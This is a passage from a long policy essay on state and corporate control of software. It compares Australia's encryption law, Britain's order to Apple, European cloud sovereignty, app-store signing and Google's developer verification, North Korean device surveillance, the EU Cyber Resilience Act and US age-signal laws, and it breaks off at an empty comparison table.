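The Act forbids agencies from demanding a "systemic weakness", meaning one that would affect a whole class of products. Critics doubted that this protected much, because a tool built to open one suspect's phone might work on every phone of the same model. The secrecy rules also meant that an Australian company could not prove to its customers that it had received no notice. In practice, the agencies mostly made voluntary requests. James Renwick, the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, reported in mid-2020 that they had issued no compulsory notices of either kind. He recommended requiring an independent body to approve any future notices.

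Some companies reported losses almost immediately. Fastmail, an email provider in Melbourne, told a parliamentary committee in early 2019 that some customers had left and had given the new law as their reason. In March 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies and governments abroad were telling him they no longer felt comfortable storing data in Australia.

The surveys are not good enough to show how common such losses were. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, asked companies about the bill in 2018, and most of those that replied expected it to harm their business. Industry groups ran another survey the following year, in which some companies said they had lost sales. Only dozens of companies replied to these surveys, and those angry about the law had the most reason to answer. The 2018 answers were also expectations, not evidence of actual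 losses.

The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for strong encryption, commissioned a study of the Act's economic effects, which George Barker and his colleagues published in 2021. They questioned companies about costs and lost business, and concluded that the law could do significant harm. Their most quoted figure, about A$1 billion in current and expected sales, came from one multinational company. Few companies took part, and they estimated their own losses, which nobody outside could check. The study also did not compare them with similar companies in a country without such a law, like New Zealand. It is evidence that at least one large company believed the Act was expensive, but it cannot support an estimate for the whole economy.

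Investment and sales since then do not suggest a general collapse. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would spend A$5 billion on computing infrastructure in Australia. Atlassian, a software company founded in Sydney whose executives had criticised the Act, increased its revenue from $1.2 billion in the year to June 2019 to $5.2 billion in the year to June 2025. Most of its customers are abroad. Atlassian might have grown faster without the law, and small security firms were probably more vulnerable because their sales depend mostly on trust.

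The Act also covers foreign companies with users in Australia. Moving a company's headquarters to Singapore would not remove its legal duties, though it might reassure buyers who judge a product by its country of origin. A law with this reach puts domestic companies at less of a legal disadvantage, if the government can enforce it abroad.

### Britain's demand to Apple

A 2016 British law gives the government a similar power to demand new capabilities. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to online backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's devices. The order covered users worldwide. The Washington Post revealed it in February, and two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain. The company could not legally confirm the order existed, but said it had never built a backdoor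 into its products and never would.

Apple challenged the order before a tribunal, and American politicians objected that Britain was demanding access to Americans' data. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, this time limited to British users. By the end of 2025 Apple had not restored the setting in Britain.

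Apple kept selling phones in Britain, and nobody has reported a fall in sales because of the dispute. British customers lost a security feature that customers in other countries kept. The government did not get the access it first sought, but it did discourage strong encryption of backups in Britain. The United States objected on behalf of its own citizens and had enough influence to make Britain retreat from a worldwide demand, which shows one way a country can limit another's surveillance.

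### Europe's push for its own cloud services

Since 2025, Europeans have worried about losing access to American technology as well as about spying. The International Criminal Court temporarily lost access to Microsoft services, and the United States restricted exports of some AI models. *Europes cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*, a Reuters report by Berro and Ersen from November 2026, describes how governments began to act on these concerns. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups of mostly European providers. That is an average of at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05 per cent of what Europe spent on cloud services in 2024. One of the winning groups included a joint venture between Google and the French company Thales.

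Surveillance is still a concern in the European cloud market. American law can compel companies to hand over data they store in Europe. Microsoft executives told the French Senate in 2025 that they could not guarantee that European data would be safe from American demands, according to InfoCom's *Χωρίς μεταβολή το ευρωπαϊκό cloud, σταθερά στο 15%* (2025). American providers have responded with European services designed to operate separately, including an Amazon project that ITPro's *US companies dominate the European cloud market* values at €7.8 billion.

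In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would make public bodies assess the risk of each service before buying it. The lowest of four levels mainly requires providers to keep data in the EU. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* explains that the Commission expects about 70 per cent of existing public-sector work to stay at this level, which American providers can meet. The third level generally requires European ownership and control, and the German article *Cloud* puts its expected share at 9 per cent. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives 1 per cent for the fourth and strictest level, which effectively excludes foreign technology.

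The proposal is not yet law. In November 2026 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators suggested extending the assessments to private companies in critical sectors, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. This would add banks, hospitals and energy companies, which spend far more than the Commission's own offices. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft is not the Parliament's final position.

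The Commission wants European providers to have 30 per cent of their home market by 2035, but its own forecasts, according to Agence Europe, are 17 per cent in the optimistic scenario, 15 per cent in the baseline and 10 per cent in the pessimistic one. The shift towards these providers is also weaker than their sales pitches suggest. Berro and Ersen report that demand at Nextcloud, which makes an alternative to Microsoft's office services, has risen about fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began. But the German provider IONOS says that fewer than one in ten discussions with public bodies lead to a contract, and that projects often take one to two years.

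Commercial pressure can also overcome a company's stated preference for local services. DeepL, a German translation company, had advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers in Europe, but in April 2026 it told them it would also use Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, argue that multinational customers wanted fast service everywhere, which DeepL could not provide from a data centre in Sweden.

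### How much business distrust costs

Forrester's $47 billion is the best estimate of sales lost in the years after the Snowden disclosures, because it is based on what customers said they had done. It comes to about $16 billion a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the world market for IT services implied by the firm's earlier forecast. Surveillance may account for only part of that loss, since most customers who cut their spending gave other reasons. The loss in cloud services was too small to noticeably slow the American companies' growth.

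Governments are the most likely to act on distrust, because they have secrets that foreign intelligence agencies want and can choose a supplier for reasons other than price. Banks and other businesses whose regulators ask where their data is come next. Some individuals and small businesses also leave, and companies like ServInt and Fastmail notice because they have few other customers. Most large companies encrypt more, ask for a local data centre or do nothing.

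Distrust of licensed software could cost companies more than the Snowden disclosures did. After the disclosures, a business could encrypt its files before sending them to Microsoft, and the NSA would get nothing useful from Microsoft. If a government required monitoring software on the computer, that software could read the files before they were encrypted, and a worried customer would have to buy a different computer.

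## Phones that run only approved software

Few customers who distrusted American cloud services would have given up a phone because its maker decides what it can run. Apple has reviewed the apps in its iPhone store since it opened in 2008, and Google is extending a looser check to Android phones worldwide. Critics of software licensing need to explain how programmers have earned hundreds of billions of dollars under Apple's control. North Korea uses the same techniques to control what its people read and watch.

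### How a phone refuses a program

The maker of a locked phone has two matching keys. It signs programs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and builds the public key into every phone. The public key can check signatures but not make them. To sign a program, the maker first computes its hash, a number that changes if the program changes in any way.

In a common method called RSA, the public key is a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 33, and the private key is another number, such as 7. If a program's hash is 4, the maker raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The phone raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves 4. That matches the hash, so the phone accepts the program. If someone altered the program and its hash became 5, the phone would refuse it. Anyone can work out the 7 from 3 and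 33, but real keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from those.

This check would be useless if someone could replace the software that performs it, so the phone also checks its own software as it starts. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence. The processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which the factory puts into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. This program contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. If either check fails, startup stops, and the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore its factory settings. Once the kernel is running, it blocks any app without a valid signature.

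Many owners have tried to modify the operating system to add features, according to lecture notes from MIT PDOS, a computer systems research group. Sometimes they have succeeded. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the read-only program, which affected every iPhone model released from 2011 to 2017. Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold. The flaw was of little use against strangers, because an attacker needed the phone in hand and the effect ended when the phone restarted. But a state that relied on such a lock to keep a dangerous program off every phone would have had to wait for people to replace the affected models.

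Remote attestation gives a bank proof that a customer's phone has passed these checks. In a typical design, each stage of the start-up stores a hash of the next stage in a protected part of the chip, where nobody can erase it until the phone restarts. The bank sends the phone a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The bank then compares the hashes with those of systems it trusts. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The proof shows which software the phone started, but that software may still have flaws.

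Attestation can enforce an allowlist without blocking any software on the device. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, runs well on Google's own phones, but some banking apps reject it because Google has not certified it. Its users can run what they like but lose access to those apps. A government could similarly reject tax returns from devices that fail attestation, or deny them mobile service. It would learn which devices had failed without reading anyone's files.

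### Apple's review

An iPhone developer pays Apple $99 a year and submits each app and each update for review. Apple's staff check each one against published rules on safety, privacy, payments and quality. Apple says it reviews 90 per cent of submissions within a day, whereas China's games regulator allows itself about four months. According to its transparency report, Apple reviewed 7.77 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.93 million, or about a quarter. The most common reason for rejection was performance, which includes crashes and unfinished apps. Developers can fix the problem and resubmit, so the number of apps that never appeared is much smaller.

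During a lawsuit brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Apple said it had about 500 app reviewers. If it still had 500 in 2024, they could have spent about seven minutes on each submission. Reviews can be this short because automatic tools scan each app first and reviewers look at the finished product, not its source code. Some fraud still gets through. In 2021 The Washington Post judged nearly 2 per cent of the 1,000 highest-earning apps to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from customers.

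Apple has also had to decide whether to allow interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, because approving one can amount to approving everything it runs. Its rules forbid apps to download code that changes what they do, except for apps that teach programming. In June 2024 it refused UTM SE, an app that imitates a PC and runs other operating systems, but it accepted the app a month later. An iPhone can therefore run old versions of Windows and their programs inside an approved app, though slowly, because Apple does not let the app translate them into the processor's own instructions. Web pages also run code that Apple has never reviewed. Apple can tolerate unreviewed code because the phone confines each app to its own files, so a malicious program inside UTM SE cannot read the owner's messages.

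Apple takes 30 per cent of most sales of digital goods in apps, but 15 per cent from developers who earn up to $1 million a year and from subscriptions after their first year. Developers whose apps are free or sell physical goods pay only the annual fee. In the Epic case the judge found that the App Store's operating margin was above 75 per cent, so most of the commission does not pay for reviewing apps.

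Governments also use Apple's lock. In 2022 Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' request, 1,435 of them in China. In October 2025 it removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of American immigration officers, after the US Justice Department asked it to. Most iPhone owners cannot get an app elsewhere once Apple has removed it. A government with enough influence over Apple therefore has much of the power it would have with its own signing key.

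### What Europe changed

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors, has required Apple since March 2024 to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple must still approve every app, wherever its developer sells it, but apps outside its own App Store need only pass a shorter review for malware, fraud and basic function. Apple can no longer keep apps out of other stores on grounds of taste, and in 2025 a store called AltStore PAL offered a pornographic app that Apple said it would never have sold.

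Apple also changed its fees. Developers who chose the new terms owed €0.50 for each first annual installation above a million, even if customers got the app from another store. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple appealed and changed its fees again that summer. One of the new stores, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its operator blamed Apple's complicated and changing terms. No rival has yet become a serious competitor to the App Store in Europe, though this may be partly because most customers are content with it.

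Since December 2025, Japan has also required Apple to allow other app stores. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that it would allow them in Brazil, along with outside payments, after reaching an agreement with the country's competition regulator.

### Google's register of Android developers

Android owners have long been able to install apps from websites or rival stores, a practice called sideloading. In August 2025 Frey, a Google vice-president, announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025) that developers would have to register with Google before people could install their apps on "certified" devices, which come with Google's services. The rule would begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and later apply everywhere. F-Droid, a store for free software, puts certified devices at more than 95 per cent of Android devices outside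 China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Google verifies the developer's identity but does not review the app. A developer normally provides a government identity document, pays $25 and proves they hold the key that signs each app. Android Authority, a news site, explains that developers keep their private keys, so Google cannot sign apps in their name. Registration gives Google power over apps because it can block every app from a developer it has caught spreading malware. China's industry ministry collects much the same details from app owners.

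Google's main reason for requiring developer verification is fraud. Its *Android developer verification* describes a common scam in Southeast Asia. A caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and persuades them to install a "verification app". The app intercepts the codes the bank sends, and the thief empties the account. Frey wrote that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded internet sources than in its own store, but did not give the number of installations or victims behind the ratio. Brazil's banking federation and the Indonesian and Thai governments supported the plan.

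Google introduced identity checks in its own store in 2023, which provides some evidence on whether they work. According to its annual reports, Google banned 173,000 developer accounts in 2022, 333,000 in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and just over 80,000 in 2025. The fall since 2023 fits the claim that repeat offenders find it harder to return, but it could also mean that Google became worse at catching them. Tens of thousands of bad accounts still got into the store despite the checks.

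The F-Droid developers objected that Google would become the gatekeeper for all Android apps, as heise online's *F-Droid* reports. In February 2026, 41 organisations, including F-Droid and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, signed an open letter, which Nextcloud (2026) published in full. The signatories argued that people who had chosen not to use Google's store should not need its permission to distribute software elsewhere. They also feared that a database of every developer would expose activists whose work was illegal in their own countries, and that Google would learn what its competitors were building. They asked Google to drop the plan.

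Google had already made two concessions in 2025. In September Google (2025) announced free accounts that would let teachers, students and hobbyists share apps with a limited number of devices without showing a government identity document. In November it promised to let experienced users install unregistered apps after a one-time procedure. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) later described the steps. The owner turns on a setting meant for developers, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and confirms their identity again. Forsythe, who directs Android app safety at Google, explained that scammers stay on the line and hurry their victims. Restarting ends the call, and the wait gives the victim time to think.

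This seems a sensible defence against that kind of scam, and it leaves the final decision with the owner. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a poll in which 82 per cent of respondents called the procedure excessive or said it made Android less open. They were readers of a site for Android enthusiasts, who are unlikely to need protection from a caller pretending to be their bank.

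The rule that took effect on 30 September 2026 was much narrower than announced. Frey had said it would cover any app installed on a certified device in the four countries. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), it began with seven stores, including Google's own and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. Apps from other stores and direct downloads were not yet subject to it, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026) mentions early reports from users that apps from F-Droid and GitHub were affected too. Google is more likely to know what it switched on, and the users may have seen one of Android's older security warnings. Either way, the first phase mostly affected developers who already dealt with a large store, so it gives little indication of what will happen to developers who avoid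 large stores.

The harder test will be the worldwide rollout in 2027. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google will start in January with the same seven stores, then extend verification to every source over several months. UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027* reports that instructions for developers suggest it will be fully working by 1 March. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of installations. It has raised the limit for hobbyists' accounts from 20 devices to 50.

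The rule will not apply to several groups. Developers can still install their own apps from a computer without registering, and employers can install whatever they like on phones they manage. The checks do not run in countries under comprehensive American sanctions or on phones without Google's services, which include most phones in China. Developers in the sanctioned countries cannot register, so an Iranian programmer's app would install normally in Iran but not on the phone of an Iranian living in Germany. Google says people who already use an unregistered app will need the one-day procedure even to update it. Some will probably not bother and will go without security fixes, although the rule is meant to improve security.

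### North Korea's locked devices

Most North Koreans with a phone or computer can reach only a domestic network, not the internet. In 2015, the German security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess examined the country's Red Star operating system, a version of Linux that looks like Apple's desktop software. Red Star checks its own important files and restarts the computer if someone has altered them. Each Red Star computer also adds its own mark, derived from its hard disk's serial number, to the documents, pictures and videos that reach it. Anyone able to decode the marks could trace which machines had handled a forbidden film and in what order.

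The following year, Grunow, Schiess and a colleague reported on Woolim, a North Korean tablet made in China that ran Android and lacked the parts needed for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The tablet opened a file only if the government had signed it or the tablet itself had created it, so a photograph taken on one person's tablet would not open on another's. The rule covered documents and media as well as programs, so people could not bring in unapproved code as a file and run it in an approved interpreter, as they can under an ordinary allowlist. It also prevented them from exchanging harmless files.

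The tablet also took a picture of the screen whenever someone opened an app. The owner could see these pictures but not delete them, so they served as a reminder of the monitoring. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of the country. It took a picture of the screen every five minutes and stored it where the owner could not see it. It also replaced the Korean words for "South Korea" with "puppet state" as people typed. Officials could view the pictures on the phone itself, so the system did not need a constant connection to a central office.

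Martyn Williams and Schiess studied these controls in *Project Reveal*, a 2022 report for the American organisation Lumen. They interviewed two people who had got round the controls on their phones before leaving the country. The practice still seemed rare, but the government had recently changed its laws against phone tampering, so it apparently took the problem seriously.

Foreign media circulate far more widely in North Korea than altered phones do. South Korea's Ministry of Unification published a survey of more than 6,000 North Korean refugees in 2024. Of those who left between 2016 and 2020, 83 per cent had watched foreign videos, compared with about 8 per cent of those who left before 2000. The sample probably overstates viewing, since most refugees come from provinces near the Chinese border, and people who have seen foreign films may be more likely to leave. But even half that share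 of the population would mean millions of people had broken the rules.

North Koreans could watch banned media because many devices had no lock. Cheap Chinese video players were common in North Korean towns by 2015, and they played any file. The government responded mainly with punishment. A December 2020 law set sentences of up to 15 years for watching South Korean media and allowed the death penalty for distributing it on a large scale. The government also closed the border that year because of the pandemic, and few people have left since, so nobody has a good estimate of how much viewing has fallen.

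### Three systems compared

| | Apple's iPhone | Certified Android devices | North Korean devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing key | Apple | Each developer, with Google keeping the register | The state, plus a key in each device for the owner's own files |
| What needs approval | Every app and update | The developer's identity | Apps, documents and media |
| What the authority can observe | What people get from its store | Who makes each app, and which apps its malware scanner finds | What is on the screen, and which computers a file has passed through |
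| Who escapes | Developers testing their own apps, some large employers, and anyone using a web page | Developers installing from a computer, managed phones, and owners who complete the one-day procedure | Owners of unlocked foreign devices, and programmers the state trusts |

Apple can block a program without watching its customers because the phone checks whether the program is approved. Google's register requires more information about developers than about users. North Korea needs screenshots because it wants to control what people read and say, and a signature check does not reveal what someone has typed. The critics' first premise, that enforcement needs surveillance, is therefore too strong for a rule about which apps a phone may run. It is closer to the truth for a rule about content, or for one that must also cover people with unlocked machines.

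The same kind of lock can serve different interests. Doctorow warned in his 2011 talk that repressive governments might withhold signatures from operating systems that did not spy on their users. North Korea went further and built spying into its own operating system. Apple and the North Korean state both check signatures, but Apple does so mainly to protect its customers and its commission.

### Why app makers prospered

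Apple announced in January 2023 that developers had earned $320 billion through the App Store since 2008. People spend about twice as much in Apple's store as in Google's, although there are many more Android phones. Apple's customers are richer on average, which probably explains much of the difference, so these figures do not prove that tighter restrictions increase app sales. They do show that developers can earn substantial income even when every app is reviewed.

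The lock has helped small developers in some ways. A customer can try an app from an unknown developer without much fear that it will damage the phone, and can pay without giving that developer a card number. Dong Nguyen, a programmer in Hanoi, made the game *Flappy Bird* in a few days in 2013. In early 2014 it was the most downloaded free game in Apple's American store, and he told The Verge that it earned about $50,000 a day from advertising. Few people would have installed a PC program from an unknown Vietnamese developer so readily. A licence that cost $500 and took a month to get might have stopped him, but Apple's $99 fee and short wait did not.

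Developers, however, write iPhone apps on Apple's Mac computers, which can run programs that Apple has never seen. A programmer may build and test a new version 40 times in a day, and Apple reviews only the version meant for customers. If each test needed approval that took a day, one day's work would take 40 days. Chinese game studios also depend on the freedom to test without approval, since they need a licence to publish a game but not to write one.

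People can also leave a private system. A customer who dislikes Apple's rules can buy an Android phone, and a developer whose app Apple rejects can often publish it as a website. Competition authorities in Europe, Japan and Brazil have forced Apple to change some of its rules. If a state imposed the same restriction on every device sold in the country, customers would have to go abroad to buy one without it, and no regulator could overrule the authority that approved software. The state could also punish people for using an unapproved program, whereas Apple can only refuse to run it.

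A state that wanted to keep dangerous programs off all computers would have to lock programmers' machines too, or license the people who used them, because anyone with an open machine could run the programs there. Even North Korea lets the programmers it needs use ordinary computers connected to the internet. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that North Koreans working in information technology, mostly from abroad, earned between $250 million and $600 million a year for the country.

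A democracy would have to exempt far more people, including students, scientists, accountants who write small programs and most developers on GitHub. A licence strict enough to keep many people out would also stop many beginners from ever starting. Coding agents make it harder to decide how strict to be, because someone who has never learned to program can now ask for a program and run it the same afternoon.

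## Conditions on ordinary software in European and American law

Apple can enforce conditions on iPhone apps because iPhones run only apps that meet them. The European Union and several American states are setting conditions on ordinary software without requiring any such lock. The European rules cover security, while the American ones require operating systems to give apps their users' approximate ages. Montana, by contrast, has passed a law limiting its government's power to restrict computing.

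### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers almost any hardware or software that can connect to a network or another device, including routers, baby monitors, operating systems, games and phone apps. It also covers any remote service that a product needs to work, such as the server that lets people control their heating from a phone. Websites that do not support a product fall outside the Act, and cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules.

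A maker selling such a product in the EU must release it without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and keep a list of its software components. It must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)*. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. Products that meet the requirements carry the CE mark, as toys and electrical goods already do. Importers and distributors must check what they sell, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Published the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

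Before going on sale, a product needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The European Commission expected makers to do this themselves for about nine products in ten. Makers of operating systems, browsers and password managers may assess their own products only if they follow approved European standards. Otherwise an outside body must examine the product. Firewalls always need an outside examination, and the Commission may require a security certificate for smart cards and a few other critical products. The Act does not amount to licensing for most software, because nobody outside the company has to approve it before sale.

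The Act also avoids the delay that a licence for every release would cause. A maker needs a new assessment only after a substantial change to the product, and a security fix that leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not count as such a change.

A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €250 million. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The duty to report exploited flaws followed on 11 September 2026. The rest applies from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024) by the Polish research institute NASK, so only forecasts of the Act's economic effects exist.

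### What the Commission expected it to cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that companies would spend up to €29 billion on compliance, about 2 per cent of the market's turnover of about €1,485 billion. It expected companies to save between €180 billion and €290 billion a year from fewer and less costly security incidents.

The cost estimate is the sum of what makers would spend on security work, assessments, documents and reports. The savings are much harder to estimate, because the Commission had to assume how many incidents safer products would prevent, and nobody has reliable records of how many incidents come from flawed products rather than, for example, stolen passwords. But the conclusion does not depend on a precise estimate. If the real savings were only a fifth of the Commission's lower figure, they would still be €36 billion a year.

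Makers pay most of the cost and their customers get most of the benefit, which helps explain why the market had not produced secure products on its own. The Act imposes the cost on everyone who sells in Europe, including foreign companies, so European companies are at no disadvantage at home. European companies could lose some sales elsewhere if they raised their prices to cover the cost and foreign customers did not value the extra security.

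Critics have objected more to the reporting rule than to the cost. In October 2023 about 50 security experts warned in an open letter that government agencies across the EU would acquire a list of unrepaired software flaws, which spies might use or thieves might steal. A licensing office would create a similar risk for trade secrets, but would hold far more information. The final Act kept the 24-hour deadline but allows officials to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

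### Free software in the European rules

The Act applies only to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Charging a price counts, and so can selling technical support at a profit, using a free program to sell other services, or demanding personal data for unrelated purposes. A student who publishes a free program on GitHub and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act, and neither does a programmer who contributes code to someone else's free project. Non-profit organisations can develop free software outside the Act if they spend any surplus on their non-profit aims.

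The 2022 draft was much less clear about this. The Python Software Foundation, which maintains the programming language, warned in 2023 that it might become liable for any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products. The final text created a separate category for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but do not face fines.

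The Act still covers free code that a company builds into a product it sells. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Volunteers maintained it, and companies around the world had built it into their products. Under the Act, each company would be responsible for repairing its own product, and the volunteers would not have to guarantee anything to its customers. This seems sensible, since the companies have the money and know who their customers are.

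### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to operating systems on computers, phones and any other "general purpose computing device". According to GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of the device's main user when someone sets up an account. It then assigns the user to one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. Developers must request the bracket when a user downloads and opens their app, and the operating system must supply it without revealing the birth date.

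If a mother sets up a laptop for her 11-year-old son and enters his birth date, a game he installs receives only a signal that he is under 13. The law treats anyone who receives the signal as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range. Federal privacy law requires a company that knows a child is under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's data. If the developer has clear and convincing evidence that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that evidence instead. The signal does not stop any program from running.

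Nobody checks the answer given during set-up. *AB 1856* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend the Act, acknowledges that a child can easily lie when a website asks for a birth date. It favours the signal because the alternatives have serious drawbacks. Checking identity documents would mean sending them to dozens of companies, and many teenagers have none. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires a lot of personal data and works worst near the age limits. California is relying on parents to set up their children's devices and answer honestly.

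Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones. A company that negligently ignored the law for 100,000 children could owe up to $250 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and companies that try in good faith to comply are not liable for wrong signals.

### How free software projects responded

AB 1043 had no exemption for free operating systems such as Linux, many of which are made by volunteers who collect no information about their users. PC Gamer's *Resistance to operating system age checks* describes how some of these projects looked for a way to comply. Jef Spaleta, who leads the Fedora version of Linux, suggested storing users' ages in a file on their own computers for apps to read. Aaron Rainbolt, who contributes to the security-focused systems Kicksecure and Whonix, said they did not want to block Californians and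 were looking for a method that would not be "a privacy disaster".

Other projects preferred to withdraw from places with such laws. In February 2026 MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, changed its licence to forbid Californians to use it on desktop computers from the law's effective date. It called the ban temporary and soon drafted a plan for storing ages in a protected file. The developers of DB48X, free software for programmable calculators, told residents of California and Colorado that they could not use it once their states' laws took effect. They thought it probably counted as an operating system under those laws and said it could not check ages. According to Windows Central's *I knew Linux PCs would get a free pass*, GrapheneOS, the security-focused version of Android, said it would accept being unable to sell devices in a region rather than comply.

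MidnightBSD excluded Californians only through a sentence in its licence, which could not stop them from downloading a copy. PC Gamer pointed out that this left the Californian authorities to find such users, and doubted that they could. They would have had to search people's computers or monitor their downloads to identify a few users of an obscure system. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age-verification law after backlash* reported that developers also asked how the state could enforce the law against projects that anyone may copy and continue under another name.

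The threat of losing a market has little effect on developers who sell nothing. Apple changed the iPhone's socket to keep its European customers, but a volunteer project that gave up California's 39 million inhabitants would lose no revenue. The law did influence volunteer developers, some of whom started designing age files while others withdrew permission. But they could have ignored it at little risk, so it mostly affected the conscientious ones.

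### What California exempted

California enacted an exemption in AB 1856, which the legislature passed in August 2026 without a vote against it and the governor signed on 10 September (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1856*, 2026). The amended Act does not count anyone as an operating system provider for distributing an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute it. The exemption covers Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and most other versions of Linux, according to Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android remain subject to the Act. It is unclear whether the exemption covers SteamOS, Valve's Linux system for games, because Valve supplies it with a shop program that is not open source.

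The exemption may be broader than the legislature intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it applies to an entity that distributes any qualifying operating system "or application", so Microsoft and Google could try to claim it. Both companies, like Apple, publish some software under qualifying licences. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would exempt the companies that supply most of the operating systems in use.

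The exemption is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because it changes the definition of an operating system provider but not that of a developer. A volunteer who publishes a free app in Apple's or Google's store must still request the age signal, even though someone who publishes a free operating system has no such duty. California's definition of an app store covers any public website that helps people download other developers' applications, so it might include GitHub.

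AB 1856 also dropped the original Act's definition of a user as a child, which conflicted with the signal's bracket for adults. The amended Act leaves out operating systems that have no account set-up and prohibits requests for the signal that no law requires. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the duties to browsers and websites. In May, the digital-rights group EFF welcomed the exemption for free software but opposed this extension as a threat to privacy and free speech. The legislature removed the browser and website duties before the final vote, according to Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*.

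The exemption protects the makers of Linux but does not guarantee that Linux users can run every app. If an app expects an age signal and receives none, its developer may treat the user as a child or refuse service. GrapheneOS users already have a similar problem with banks that accept only phones certified by Google.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado's governor signed a similar law in June 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2028. *Senate Bill 26-051* applies only to operating system providers that run a commercial app store or supply one with the system. It excludes code repositories such as GitHub, and apps that do not process personal data. Adults can choose the over-18 age bracket without giving a birth date.

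Colorado's exemption for free software covers app developers as well as operating systems, but it also requires that the provider not use technical or contractual restrictions to stop people from installing modified versions. A phone maker that published its operating system's code but locked the phone against altered copies would not qualify, though it might under California's wording.

Carl Richell, the head of System76, a small Colorado company that sells computers with Linux installed, helped obtain the exemption. FOSS Force's *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age‑Verification Laws* estimates that System76 has about 50 employees and Tuxedo, a similar company, just over 25. It argues that the cost of compliance would probably have driven both out of Colorado and California, but does not estimate that cost. Fedora's suggestion of a local file implies that the software might have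 been cheap, but a small company would also have had to pay for legal advice and risk large penalties.

New York's bill is stricter. The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8102* (2025), did not allow users to state their own age without other evidence. The second, the New York State Senate's *S. 8102--A* (2025), required methods that "reasonably prevent against circumvention" and applied to device makers, app stores and anyone who developed or distributed an operating system. The third, the New York State Senate's *S. 8102--B* (2025), requires only operating system providers to check age and leaves the choice of acceptable methods to state rules. None of the three exempts free software. The bill is still in committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8102* (2025). New York enacted a separate age-assurance law in May 2026 for online platforms that minors are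 likely to use, according to the legal database Ungovr.

| | European Union | California | Colorado | New York bill (third version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
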